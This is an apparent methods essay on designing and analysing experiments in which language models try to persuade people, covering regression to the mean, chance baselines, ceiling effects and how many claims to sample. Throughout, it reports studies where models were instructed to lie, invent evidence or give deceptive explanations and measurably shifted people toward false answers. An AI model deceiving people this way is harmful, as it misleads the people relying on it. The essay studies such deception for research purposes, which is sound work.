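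People who already agree with a position have less room on a rating scale to move further toward it, which may partly explain a result in *Can LLMs Persuade Humans with Deception?* (Yeo, Jin and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 602 people rated their agreement with positions on topics such as lab-grown meat, on a scale from 1 to 7, before and after reading an AI's argument. Arguments built on invented or selective evidence succeeded in 35.2 percent of trials when they supported the reader's existing view, and 69.7 percent when they opposed it. Any movement in the argument's direction counted as success, but someone who starts at 6 can move up only one step or down five, and someone who starts at 7 can't move up at all.

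Yeo and colleagues conclude that deception is most effective when it overturns what people already think. Their comparison with a group that read only factual arguments is better evidence, because both groups had the same room to change their beliefs. When the argument opposed the reader's view, invented or selective evidence changed beliefs more than facts alone did.

### Drift without persuasion

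Extreme ratings tend to move toward the average when people answer again, even if nobody has tried to persuade them. This regression to the mean happens because an extreme rating partly reflects a mood or guess that has usually changed by then.

If M is the average rating in the whole group, and r is the correlation between first and second ratings, then the expected second rating is roughly

M + r × (first rating − M)

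If answers average 40 both times and the correlation between first and second answers is 0.7, people who first answered 90 will average 75 the second time, a fall of 15 points without any persuasion. Barnett, van der Pols and Dobson (2005) note in *Regression to the mean* that this effect is larger when there is more measurement error and when researchers follow up only people chosen for their first score.

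Choosing people who are unsure, as Costello and colleagues did, reduces the drift only if the average rating, M, is also near the middle. People who first answered 50 fall to 47 if M is 40, but to 38 if most people reject the claim and M is 10. An AI that argued against such a claim would seem to have lowered their ratings by 12 points even if it had no effect.

Medical researchers face the same difficulty. Cambridge University Press' *The Mean Side of the Force* (2022) gives the example of a trial that admits only patients with a diastolic blood pressure of at least 95, whose readings will tend to improve even without treatment. The remedy is to select the patients first and then randomly assign them to treatment or control. In a belief experiment, a control group corrects for the drift only if its members were selected in the same way as the treatment group, because a control group drawn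 from everybody would start near 40 and hardly drift.

Random assignment can still leave the groups slightly unequal by chance, and the statistician Martin Bland has shown with simulations that subtracting the first ratings doesn't correct this. Suppose the persuaded group starts at 44 and the control group at 40, with M at 42 and r at 0.7. If the persuasion has no effect, the first group falls to 43.4 and the second rises to 40.6, so the difference in changes is −1.2 points. Comparing the final ratings of people who started at the same level avoids this error, and a regression that includes the starting belief makes that comparison for everyone at once. In large groups, the imbalance is usually too small to matter.

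### An AI that always disagrees

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, deliberately chose questions according to how confident each participant was. They wrote 30 questions with two possible answers: 15 on physics, six on probability, five on general facts and four on logic. One asks what happens to the water level in a swimming pool when someone moves a rock from a floating canoe into the water. (It goes down.)

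In a norming study, 90 students answered an average of 47 percent of the questions correctly, slightly below the 50 percent expected from guessing, and their average confidence was 64 percent. Only 19 percent answered the canoe question correctly. The easiest question, which 88 percent answered correctly, asked whether a person is more likely to win the Powerball lottery or die on a one-mile drive to buy the ticket.

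In Experiment 1, 123 students answered all the questions and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100 percent. They then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model instructed to argue for an assigned answer and allowed to lie. The first four conversations covered the two right answers and the two wrong answers that the participant was most confident about. The AI argued for the correct answer in all four, in two or in none, which gave it a track record. Participants learned the correct answer after each conversation.

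For the last conversation, the researchers randomly chose either the participant's right answers or their wrong ones, then used the answer from that group that the participant was least confident about. Average confidence in these answers was 21 percent. The AI always argued for the other option, and participants adopted it 79 percent of the time. Their confidence moved 33 points towards the AI's answer, on a scale where 100 points separate certainty in one answer from certainty in the other.

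The AI won 95 percent of final conversations when it had always been right in earlier conversations, 80 percent when it had been right half the time, and 61 percent when it had always been wrong. In Experiment 2, where participants received no feedback, the corresponding figures were 90, 88 and 89 percent.

Accuracy on the last question in Experiment 1 fell only from 51 to 47 percent, because the AI persuaded some people to abandon correct answers and others to abandon wrong ones. Recording accuracy alone would have missed most of these changes.

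### How many would have switched anyway

People who barely trust their own answer may give a different one next time without any advice. Jones and colleagues therefore compared the AI's success with a chance baseline, the probability that a participant would switch unprompted:

(1 − c) / 2

The baseline rate of switching is (1 − c) ÷ 2, where c is the participant's confidence before the conversation, from 0 to 1. Someone with no confidence should switch half the time, and someone who is certain should never switch. At the average confidence of 0.21, the baseline is 0.79 ÷ 2, or about 40 percent. Out of 100 such participants, 79 changed their answer and about 40 would have done so anyway, so the AI accounts for about 39 of the switches.

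The 33-point change in confidence has no such baseline. If all these answers were blind guesses, people answering a second time without advice would split evenly between the options. Their average confidence in their original answer would then fall from 21 to 0, a drop of about 10 points on the scale Jones and colleagues used. This could account for nearly a third of the measured change.

The baseline depends on an assumption about what participants mean by their ratings. Someone who reads "confidence" as the chance of being right will rate a guess at 50 percent. The formula then predicts that they will switch a quarter of the time, but the real figure is closer to half. A group that answered twice without advice would have made it possible to measure the baseline instead of assuming it, but none of the four experiments included one.

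The other experiments used different answers for the last conversation. In Experiment 3, with 420 students, the AI always argued against the correct answer that the participant was most confident about. Experiment 4 compared human persuaders with GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, and used adults recruited online. Its last question came from answers that participants were confident about, half of them right and half wrong.

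| Last conversation with the AI | Average confidence beforehand | Expected to switch by chance | Switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 21% | 40% | 79% |
| Experiment 2 | 23% | 39% | 89% |
| Experiment 3 | 95% | 3% | 42% |
| Experiment 4 | 90% | 5% | about 71% |

The AI's success rate in Experiment 3 was about half that in Experiment 1, but both rates exceeded chance by about 39 points. As a share of the people who would otherwise have kept their answer, that gain was about 65 percent in Experiment 1 and 40 percent in Experiment 3. All three comparisons are correct, so reporting only one can be misleading.

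The experiments also differed in the model, the participants and the AI's track record, so differences between the rows don't come from confidence alone. Comparisons within each experiment are more reliable, and in all four, more confident participants were harder to persuade.

In Experiment 3, when the AI argued against a confident answer in one of the first four conversations, confidence moved 53 points toward the AI's position. When it argued for the participant's answer, confidence in that answer fell 8 points. These participants started out about 87 percent confident, so they had little room to become more confident, and regression to the mean would have lowered their confidence. Some had also learned that this AI was usually wrong, which would give them reason to doubt an answer it supported.

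### When being right helped the AI

In the last conversation of Experiment 1, arguing for the truth gave the AI no advantage. It won 76 percent of the time when it argued for the right answer and 82 percent when it argued for the wrong one, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

To get a larger sample, Jones and colleagues pooled 677 conversations from all four experiments in which the AI disagreed with the participant. They used only first and last conversations, because in the ones between, an AI that argued for the truth had usually already proved reliable. The AI won 81 percent of the time when it argued for the truth and 71 percent when it argued for a falsehood. But nearly all of this advantage came from participants who had been confident, based on the success rates predicted by the researchers' statistical model.

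| Participant's confidence | AI argues for the truth | AI argues for a falsehood | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 82% | 1 point |
| 90% | 77% | 60% | 17 points |

Greater confidence protected people who were right much more than people who were wrong. An experimenter who tested only uncertain participants might conclude that truth doesn't help a persuader, and one who tested only confident participants might conclude that it helps a lot, but neither conclusion would hold for the other group.

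The AI also conceded more often when it had to defend a falsehood. One question concerned a sourdough starter that doubles every day and fills its jar on day 10, which means the jar is half full on day 9. When the AI was asked to argue for day 5, it conceded in 54 percent of conversations. Only 12 of the 677 pooled conversations contained a concession. Leaving them out made the overall truth advantage slightly too small to rule out chance, but strengthened the link between that advantage and confidence.

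In Experiment 4, human persuaders won 65 percent of last conversations when arguing for the truth and 33 percent when arguing for a falsehood. GPT-5 won 78 percent and 63 percent, respectively. The truth advantage was larger for humans, but the difference could be due to chance.

### Guesses and held beliefs

An AI that changes someone's answer may have overturned a belief, or it may have given an answer to someone who was only guessing. Accuracy can help distinguish these cases on questions with two options, because people who guess should be right about half the time. Only 19 percent of students answered the canoe question correctly. Even if every correct answer was a lucky guess, guessers would make up only about 38 percent of the group. The remaining 62 percent or so must have had some reason to prefer the wrong answer, such as the idea that putting a rock into water always raises the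 water level.

People can have a reason to prefer an answer without firmly believing it. In *Measuring Misperceptions?*, Graham (2022) tested how firmly people held wrong answers by asking them the same questions again weeks or months later. In one survey, 1,749 Americans chose which of four items, including foreign aid and defence, received the least federal money. Of those who first chose correctly, 65 percent gave the same answer one to three weeks later, compared with 49 percent of those who first chose wrongly. People who said they were very sure of a wrong answer were hardly more likely to repeat it than people who said they were unsure.

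In two further surveys, on political controversies, participants gave the probability that their answer was right. The average probability they gave their original answer later fell from 0.85 to 0.79 among those who were right, and from 0.74 to 0.55 among those who were wrong. Across his surveys, people who had claimed complete certainty later gave their original answer a probability of about 0.95 if it was right, but only about 0.75 if it was wrong.

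Graham calls many of these wrong answers "miseducated" guesses, which people work out on the spot from something they half remember. One Republican was 87 percent sure that Barack Obama had never released his birth certificate, reasoning that there would have been no controversy if he had. When asked again later, the same person was 75 percent sure that Obama had released it.

These results make a control group even more important, because people who are wrong drift towards the truth faster than people who are right drift away from it. Suppose an AI argues for the truth with people who start at 0.74 on a wrong answer, and for a falsehood with people who start at 0.85 on a right one. The drift in Graham's political surveys would add 19 points to the first effect and 6 to the second, creating a truth advantage of 13 points even if the AI had no effect. The drift within a single session is probably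 smaller, since people remember what they said a few minutes earlier.

Graham's findings suggest another explanation for the results of Jones and colleagues. If 90 percent confidence in a wrong answer reflects a weaker belief than 90 percent confidence in a right one, participants with equal confidence ratings were not equally hard to persuade. This difference could explain some of the 17-point advantage, but it can't easily explain all of it. In Experiment 3, some participants received a one-line hint that named an answer without arguing for it. Among those who got no feedback, a hint that contradicted them succeeded 25 percent of the time when it was true and 32 percent when it was false. If confident wrong answers were simply easier to change, true hints should have succeeded more often than false ones. It seems that people who are right also know something that helps them recognize a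 bad argument.

A "don't know" option removes many blind guesses. If 20 percent of people choose it on a two-option question and would otherwise have guessed, wrong answers should fall by about 10 percentage points. Graham points out that the people who still answer aren't all firm believers, because those who make miseducated guesses think they have an answer. Cautious people with partial knowledge may also choose "don't know". An experimenter can ask everyone who chooses it which answer they lean towards, and report their belief shifts separately.

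Confidence scales are more informative if participants know what the numbers mean. In *Experimental Measurement of Misperception in Political Beliefs*, Carlson and Hill asked for beliefs as probabilities and paid small sums for accuracy to separate uncertainty from error. Graham tried a training exercise of 60 to 90 seconds in which participants read about an imaginary person answering a question on the price of petrol, guessed how certain that person should be, and then saw the most suitable rating with an explanation. The exercise made wrong answers about 40 percent more stable.

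### Choosing claims with room to move

A norming study can find claims that start near the middle of the scale, and the published norms provide a first list for trivia. Jones and colleagues used students from the same university for their norming study and Experiment 1, and average accuracy was almost the same in both (47 and 49 percent). Scores for single questions are much less precise. With 90 people, a question that half of them answer correctly has a margin of error of about 10 points.

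The average can also hide how people are divided. Velutharambath, Wührl and Klinger (2024), in *Can Factual Statements be Deceptive?*, needed statements that some people believe and others reject. They were building a collection of German texts in which people argue for a statement whether or not they believe it. They picked 50 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether language models repeat common misconceptions, and asked 151 people to rate their belief in each from 1 to 5. The questions included whether eating watermelon seeds causes indigestion. They then gave every question a score:

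[0.8 × (n₅ − n₁) + 0.2 × (n₄,₅ − n₁,₂)] ÷ N

Here N is the number of people, n₅ and n₁ are the numbers who chose 5 and 1, n₄,₅ is the number who chose 4 or 5, and n₁,₂ is the number who chose 1 or 2. A score near zero means the two sides balance, and Velutharambath and colleagues kept the 30 questions with the most divided beliefs. But the score is zero when half the people choose 1 and half choose 5, and also when everybody chooses 3. In a persuasion experiment, people in the first group can move in only one direction, while people in the second have plenty of room to move in both. Experimenters should therefore look at the whole spread of ratings as well as the average.

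Another method is to write a true and a false form of each item, such as "The Pacific is larger than the Atlantic" and the reverse, and show each to half of the participants. This keeps the subject and vocabulary the same, but it doesn't equalise the room for change. People who rate the true form at 70 should rate the false form at 30, so an AI has 30 points to gain by arguing for the true form and 70 by arguing for the false one. Comparing the two forms also shows whether people tend to agree with any statement they are given. If the ratings are 70 and 42, they add up to 112 instead of 100, and taking 6 points off each gives a better estimate of what people believe.

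The experimenter can give true and false claims equal room for change by pairing each true claim with a different false claim that has the same starting belief. Regression to the mean can undo this matching. Suppose true claims average 65 and false ones 35, and the experimenter picks claims of both kinds that scored 50 in a norming study. If scores correlate at 0.8 from one norming study to the next, the chosen true claims will average 53 next time and the false ones 47. The experimenter can use a second norming sample or the experiment's own control group to check whether the pairs still match. The chosen claims will also be unusual, because many people doubt the true ones and accept the false ones.

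Assigning the AI's direction at random gives the group that hears arguments for a claim and the group that hears arguments against it the same average starting belief. But a belief that starts near one end of the scale still has little room to move toward that end. For the claim at 8 in the first table, the two groups would end 20 points apart, with 18.4 of those points coming from the group that heard arguments for it.

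Jones and colleagues had the AI always oppose the participant and left to chance whether that meant arguing for the truth, so everyone had plenty of room to move toward the AI's position. But a participant's right and wrong answers are to different questions, and the wrong answers are mostly where hard questions, such as the one about the canoe, appear. Their analysis allowed for differences between questions, but a question that nearly everyone gets wrong can add very little to the comparison between arguing for the truth and arguing against it.

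Some harmful falsehoods start near the bottom of the belief scale because most people reject them, and an experimenter may want to study them for that reason. It is better to report separately how many points belief in these claims gains over a control group when the AI argues for them than to include them in a truth advantage. A rise in average belief from 8 to 14 is only six points, but it could include a few people who went from rejecting the claim to accepting it, so the experimenter should also report how many crossed the midpoint.

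## Whether results carry over between kinds of claim

An experiment on trivia and another on conspiracy theories usually also differ in their participants, AI models and rating scales, so comparing them is a poor way to learn how the kind of claim affects persuasion. Danry and colleagues and Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by testing several kinds of claim with the same procedure. Some of their findings held for every kind they tried, while others shrank or changed sign when the mix of claims changed.

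### Headlines and trivia with the same AI feedback

Danry and colleagues randomly assigned each of their 1,192 participants to a set of 28 news headlines or a set of 28 trivia statements. Participants rated 20 statements from their set on a scale from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI's feedback on each and could then revise their rating. Half of the feedback was wrong. About half of the participants saw only a verdict, such as "This is FALSE", and the others also saw an explanation by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model.

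The paper's regression gives these average ratings of false statements after the feedback.

| False statements | Feedback | After a right verdict | After a wrong verdict | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines | Verdict only | 1.68 | 2.39 | 0.71 |
| Headlines | Verdict and explanation | 1.61 | 2.64 | 1.03 |
| Trivia | Verdict only | 2.29 | 3.48 | 1.19 |
| Trivia | Verdict and explanation | 2.27 | 3.47 | 1.20 |

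Explanations widened the gap in belief between right and wrong verdicts by 0.32 points for false headlines (p = 0.009) but by only 0.01 for false trivia (p = 0.94). Danry and colleagues describe the 0.32 as the extra belief that deceptive explanations produced beyond a wrong verdict alone, but that difference is 0.25 (2.64 − 2.39). The other 0.07 comes from honest explanations, which slightly lowered belief in false headlines.

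When a deceptive explanation accompanied the wrong verdict on a true headline, belief fell by a further 0.40, not the 0.72 the paper gives. In the regression, −0.72 is the difference between the effect on true headlines and the effect on false ones, so the effect on true headlines is 0.32 − 0.72 = −0.40. The same calculation for true trivia gives 0.01 − 0.28 = −0.27. The effects for headlines and trivia therefore look more alike on true statements than on false ones.

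Explanations may well help an AI to deceive people more about news headlines than about trivia, but the data are also compatible with no difference. One result can be statistically significant and another not, even though the two don't differ significantly from each other. Here the estimates differ by 0.31. Their standard errors (the typical size of their chance errors) are 0.12 and 0.15, which gives the difference a standard error of √(0.12² + 0.15²) = 0.19 and a 95 percent range from about −0.07 to 0.69.

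The evidence is much stronger that a verdict without an explanation had more influence on trivia than on headlines. Its effect on false statements was 1.19 points for trivia and 0.71 for headlines, with a standard error of 0.14 for the difference. Danry and colleagues suggest that people have little invested in trivia and will accept an answer without reasons. Participants also said they knew less about the false trivia than about the false headlines (2.25 against 2.71 on a five-point scale). With explanations included, a deceptive AI moved people at least as far on trivia as on headlines. Which kind of claim is more vulnerable therefore depends on whether the experimenter means the whole effect of the deceptive AI or only the part that explanations add.

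Two findings carried over quite well between headlines and trivia. Participants who trusted the AI more were more easily misled by a wrong verdict on a false statement when it came without an explanation, by 0.35 points per standard deviation of trust for headlines and 0.38 for trivia. Participants rated their trust after the task, though, so some may have reported high trust because they had just followed the AI's advice. Explanations also misled participants more on both kinds of false statement when they seemed to support the verdict. GPT-4 scored this apparent support from 0 to 1, and a score of 1 rather than 0 was associated with 1.26 more points of belief for headlines and 0.73 for trivia.

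Danry and colleagues tested a narrow set of news headlines. Eleven of the 28 name Joe Biden, and many of the others concern American politics or the war in Ukraine. Only 11 of the 28 are false, including "Dick Cheney Hanged at GITMO" and "Fauci Awarded Nobel Peace Prize". In the trivia set, a few of the printed labels and explanations are wrong. GPT-3 also generated poor arguments for some of the false trivia, such as that K is worth four points in Scrabble because every consonant except B is worth four. A newer model could probably generate more believable explanations, which might then matter for trivia too.

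The conference version, *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), leaves out the comparison between headlines and trivia. Its abstract and main findings give the results for headlines, from 589 participants, but its methods section still describes a random choice between the two. The researchers hadn't preregistered the comparison, so cutting it to shorten the paper is understandable, but this makes the effect of deceptive explanations look more general than the full experiment suggests.

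### A quiz with persuaders on both sides

The quiz by Liu and colleagues first appeared in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), which reported a single study. The revised paper lists Liu as first author and adds a second study.

In Study 1, each participant answered ten two-option questions. Three came from each of three sets of 18 (trivia, "illusion" questions with mostly invented wrong answers, and forecasts), and the tenth could come from any set. A fifth of the participants worked alone. The others discussed every question with either Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet model or a human persuader who could win a £10 bonus for being persuasive. For each question, the researchers chose at random whether the persuader should argue for the right answer or the wrong one.

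They report both compliance, the share of answers that matched the persuader's side, and accuracy, the share that were correct.

| Persuader | Side | Compliance | Accuracy | Change from working alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Not applicable | 70.2% | Not applicable |
| Claude | Right answer | 88.6% | 82.4% | +12.2 |
| Human | Right answer | 85.1% | 78.0% | +7.8 |
| Claude | Wrong answer | 45.7% | 55.1% | −15.1 |
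| Human | Wrong answer | 35.4% | 62.4% | −7.8 |

Most of the gap between Claude's compliance rates for right and wrong answers would exist without any persuasion, because compliance also counts people who would have chosen the assigned answer anyway. People followed Claude 88.6 percent of the time towards right answers and 45.7 percent towards wrong ones, a gap of 43 points. Quiz takers working alone were right 70.2 percent of the time, so a persuader who said nothing would have compliance rates of about 70 percent for right answers and 30 percent for wrong ones, a gap of about 40 points.

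The changes in accuracy are a better guide because they subtract how accurate people were on their own. Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 points when it argued for the right answer and lowered it by 15.1 when it argued for the wrong one, a truth advantage of about −3 points. Schoenegger and colleagues found that this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). For human persuaders, the two changes were equal in size.

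Compliance and accuracy don't match exactly because compliance on forecasts depended on the recent trend and accuracy on the outcome.

### The same quiz with different questions

Schoenegger and colleagues repeated their analysis without the forecasts, and again without 12 questions that more than 90 percent of people working alone had answered correctly. Since forecasts made up about a third of the quiz, a reader can work out rough figures for them by subtraction.

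| Questions | Accuracy alone | Claude argues for the right answer | Claude argues for the wrong answer | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 70% | +12.2 | −15.1 | −2.9 |
| Trivia and illusion | About 80% | About +14 | About −19 | About −5 |
| Forecasts (inferred) | About 50% | About +9 | About −7 | About +2 |
| All except the 12 easiest | Lower than 70% | +15.3 | −10.9 | +4.4 |

Removing the 12 easiest questions turns an apparent advantage for falsehood into an apparent advantage for truth, even though Claude and the participants are the same. This happens because removing them reduces the ceiling effect, which had limited how much the honest persuader could improve accuracy. Neither figure measures a general truth advantage of AI persuasion, because each depends on how many easy questions the researchers happened to include.

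How far accuracy could rise or fall explains only part of this. On the trivia and illusion questions, people working alone got about 20 percent wrong. An honest Claude raised their accuracy by about 14 of the 20 possible points, and a deceptive Claude lowered it by 19 of the 80 possible points. The honest Claude therefore had a smaller effect in points but a much larger one as a share of what was possible (70 percent against 24 percent). The forecasting results are closer to even on both measures, as expected when people working alone do no better than guessing and neither they nor the persuader can know the answer.

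A deceptive persuader could also mislead some people about common knowledge. On the easy questions, about 30 percent of answers were wrong when Claude argued for the wrong option, by a rough calculation from the compliance rates, compared with fewer than 10 percent when people worked alone.

Claude's lead over the human persuaders, by contrast, barely depended on which questions were included. Its overall compliance was 7.6 points higher on the full set, 7.8 without the forecasts and 7.4 without the easiest questions. These comparisons reuse many of the same answers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate experiments. When persuaders argued for the right answer, the lead was smaller. It fell from 3.5 points to 2.7 without the easiest questions, and a lead of 2.7 points could be due to chance.

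For the revised paper, Liu and colleagues tested whether Claude's lead depended on a question's difficulty and found no sign that it did. The test used 42 questions, so it could have missed a moderate difference. Still, a finding that a particular AI persuades better than a particular group of people seems to carry over between kinds of question much more readily than a finding that truth is easier to argue for than falsehood.

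### A second model with finance and conspiracy questions

Study 2 kept the trivia and illusion questions but replaced the forecasts with six questions on finance and twelve on conspiracy theories. It also replaced Claude with DeepSeek v3, a model from a Chinese company. In this study, 374 quiz takers talked with DeepSeek and another 185 worked alone.

Across the two studies, only Claude argued about forecasts and only DeepSeek argued about conspiracies. If people had followed the AI more often on conspiracies than on forecasts, either the subject or the model could have been the reason. Liu and colleagues therefore compared the two models only on the questions that both studies used.

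| Trivia and illusion questions | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek v3 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall compliance | 67.2% | 62.6% |
| Towards right answers | 94.0% | 91.9% |
| Towards wrong answers | 40.0% | 34.7% |

The pattern is similar for both models. Claude's overall lead of 4.6 points is hard to explain by chance, but it could partly reflect differences between the two groups of participants, because the researchers recruited them separately instead of randomly assigning people to a model.

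Another drawback of mixing kinds of claim in one quiz is that someone who catches the AI lying about an easy trivia question may stop trusting it on the next question, whatever the topic. In Study 1, compliance with Claude fell by about one point with each successive question, while compliance with human persuaders held steady. Random order keeps this from favouring one kind of question, but the average for each kind still depends on what else was in the quiz. Danry and colleagues avoided the problem by showing each person only headlines or only trivia, but this made the comparison between the two kinds less precise because different people saw each kind. An experimenter can get some of the benefits of both designs by mixing the kinds and separately analysing each person's first question.

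All three models are now old. GPT-3 predates ChatGPT, and the versions of Claude and DeepSeek came out in late 2024. Two groups used newer models in their 2026 experiments, but neither repeated the comparison between kinds of claim. Jones and colleagues used only puzzles and factual questions, and Costello and colleagues used only conspiracy theories. The size of the older effects is probably a poor guide to current models, but the arithmetic of baselines and easy questions applies to any model.

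### Claims as a sample

Schoenegger and colleagues report p-values below 0.001 for Claude's overall lead over human persuaders. These p-values come from comparing quiz takers, so they support the conclusion that Claude would also lead with new quiz takers and the same 54 questions, but they don't directly support the same conclusion for new questions.

The psychologist Herbert Clark made this argument in *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* (1973). Researchers compared two classes of word, such as nouns and verbs, by testing many people on a few examples of each, then drew conclusions about nouns and verbs in general. Their statistics accounted only for differences between people. If one of the chosen nouns happened to be unusually easy, every participant would find it easy, and adding participants would make the misleading result look more certain.

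Clark proposed a test that combines two ordinary ones. F₁ measures how consistent an effect is across participants, and F₂ how consistent it is across words. From these a researcher calculates

min F′ = F₁F₂ ÷ (F₁ + F₂)

Min F′ is always smaller than both F₁ and F₂. If F₁ is 25 and F₂ is 4, min F′ is 100 ÷ 29, or about 3.4. An experiment comparing two conditions usually needs a value of about 4 to count as significant, so an effect that is very consistent across participants can't make up for being inconsistent across words.

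Wike and Church objected in 1976 that researchers hardly ever draw their words at random, so no statistical test can justify generalising to a whole language. They thought it better to repeat the experiment with new words. The objection is fair, and it applies equally to a dozen conspiracy theories picked by hand. But it doesn't justify ignoring variation between words. Researchers who draw conclusions about claims outside the list have to assume that the list resembles them in some way, and even if it does, some uncertainty remains that the usual tests leave out.

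Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012) extended Clark's argument to social psychology in *Treating Stimuli as a Random Factor in Social Psychology*. Psychologists often test reactions to a small set of photographs or descriptions. Simulations showed that ignoring differences between these items produces far too many false positives. Judd and colleagues recommended mixed models, which jointly estimate variation between participants and between items. In a later paper, they showed that with a fixed set of items, adding participants raises the chance of detecting an effect only up to a limit.

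Political scientists have since applied the same reasoning to topics. In *Generalizing Survey Experiments Using Topic Sampling* (2023), Clifford, Leeper and Rainey recommend defining a population of topics and drawing many of them at random. When they did this for party cues, which tell people where a party stands on a policy, the cues' effect varied considerably from policy to policy. Ben Tappin tested such cues on 34 American policy issues and estimated that the choice of issue alone could make results vary a third to two-thirds as much as they vary between published studies. Some research teams may therefore appear to disagree because they studied different topics.

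### How many claims are enough

Suppose an AI's real effect differs from claim to claim with a standard deviation of t points. An experimenter draws k claims at random and averages their effects. However many people take part, the choice of claims leaves a standard error of

t ÷ √k

If t is 8 points, the error is 4 points with 4 claims and 1.9 points with 18. An average effect of 6 points across 4 claims would therefore be weak evidence that the AI persuades people about such claims in general, even if a million people had taken part.

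Differences between people add to this. Suppose N participants each rate one claim before and after, half of them are in the control group, and individual belief shifts have a standard deviation of σ. The total standard error is then

√(t²/k + 4σ²/N)

The next table uses t = 8 and σ = 25.

| Number of claims | Error with 1,000 participants | Error with 10,000 participants |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
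| 18 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 50 | 1.9 | 1.2 |

With 1,000 participants, going from 4 claims to 18 improves precision far more than recruiting another 9,000 people. It is also cheaper, although each new claim has to be fact-checked. An experimenter who can check only 18 claims well will usually do better with those than with 50 doubtful ones, because claims mislabeled as true or false bias the result, and adding more claims of the same quality wouldn't remove the bias.

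A comparison between two kinds of claim includes the error from both sets of claims. Even with unlimited participants, comparing Study 2's 6 finance questions with its 12 conspiracy questions would leave a standard error of √(64/6 + 64/12) = 4 points with t at 8. A difference of 5 or 6 points would therefore be weak evidence that the two subjects differ in general. Similarly, a truth advantage calculated from 6 true and 6 false claims would have a standard error of 4.6 points.

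An experimenter can reduce that error by having the AI argue both for and against every claim, as in the quiz. If a claim is easy to argue both ways, that ease adds to both effects and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. This leaves only the variation in the truth advantage, which may be smaller.

The mixed models that researchers now use can capture the variation that t describes only if they let Claude's lead over humans vary from question to question. This requires a random slope for the persuader as well as a random intercept for the question. In their preregistered analysis of separate answers, Schoenegger and colleagues allowed for differences between participants but not between questions. Liu and colleagues later allowed for some questions being easier to win than others, but neither analysis lets Claude's lead vary by question.

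Danry and colleagues adjusted their standard errors for the grouping of ratings by headline, but such adjustments tend to understate the error when there are fewer than several dozen groups. Their 0.32 comes from 11 false headlines, so the real uncertainty is probably somewhat greater than they reported.

The formula assumes random sampling from a defined population. It doesn't apply if the list is the whole population, as when an experimenter tests every claim in one candidate's speech. It is too optimistic if the experimenter chose the claims because they were striking. Letting participants name their own theories, as Costello and colleagues did, supplies many claims at once, but many people name much the same theory, so a thousand participants contribute fewer than a thousand independent claims.

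### Reporting results claim by claim

A table with one row per claim lets readers see differences between claims that are lost in an average. The following results are invented. All six claims are false, and an AI argued against each one with some participants and for it with others.

| Claim | Starting belief | Shift towards the truth | Shift away from the truth | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
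| The Atlantic is the largest ocean | 30 | 6 | 12 | −6 |
| Baghdad is the capital of Afghanistan | 35 | 8 | 11 | −3 |
| Franklin invented the light bulb | 20 | 4 | 13 | −9 |
| Aircraft trails contain chemicals for controlling people | 55 | 15 | 8 | +7 |
| A film studio staged the moon landings | 50 | 12 | 8 | +4 |
| Drug companies are hiding a cure for cancer | 60 | 18 | 11 | +7 |

Averaged over all six claims, the AI moved people 10.5 points in each direction, so the truth advantage is zero. But the average advantage is −6 points for trivia and +6 for conspiracy theories. An experimenter who published only the overall figure would report that truth made no difference, when it made a difference for every claim in the table.

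In the rows, the trivia claims started at 35 or below and the conspiracy theories at 50 or above, so differences in how far they could move could explain much of the pattern. Averages by kind would hide this possible explanation.

Danry and colleagues' appendix may contain a real case of opposite effects. For false headlines, deceptive explanations added more belief among people who said they knew more about the subject (0.18 points per standard deviation of knowledge). For false trivia, according to the table, they added less belief among such people (−0.16 points). Pooling the two would suggest that knowledge made no difference. The trivia figure is imprecise, and it appears in the paper's text without the minus sign, so it is worth checking against the researchers' public data.

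Averaging across kinds of claim can also make equally persuasive models look different. Suppose every AI model moves people 4 points on trivia and 16 on conspiracy theories. If one team tests a model on three-quarters trivia and one-quarter conspiracy theories, it will measure an average effect of 7 points. If another team tests a different model with those proportions reversed, it will measure 13. Readers might conclude that the second model is nearly twice as persuasive. Researchers can prevent this by reporting each kind separately or by comparing models only on shared questions, as Liu and colleagues did.

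Results for single claims are noisy. With 1,000 participants and 18 claims, each claim gets about 56 people, or 28 in each group. If individual shifts have a standard deviation of 25 points, the effect for one claim has a standard error of 25 × √(2/28), or 6.7 points. Some claims will look remarkable by chance, so it would be a mistake to pick out the most extreme one for discussion.

This noise also makes the effects look more varied than they are, so an experimenter has to remove it when estimating t. If the measured effects have a standard deviation of 10 points and each has a standard error of 6, then t is √(10² − 6²), or 8. A hierarchical model, such as the one Clifford, Leeper and Rainey used, also moves each claim's estimate towards the average, moving noisier estimates further. In this example, each estimate keeps 8² ÷ 10², or 0.64, of its distance from the average. If the average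 effect is 10 points and one claim measured 25, the better estimate for that claim is 10 + 0.64 × 15 = 19.6 points. The experimenter should do this separately for each kind of claim, since moving trivia towards an average that includes conspiracy theories could understate a real difference between them.

Once t is known, the experimenter can report how much a new claim's effect is likely to differ from the average. If the average is 10 points, t is 8, and the effects follow a bell curve, about 95 percent of similar claims would have effects between −6 and 26 points. On about one claim in ten, the AI would move belief away from the position it argued for. The average might have a margin of error of only two or three points, and readers could easily mistake that for the range to expect on the next claim.
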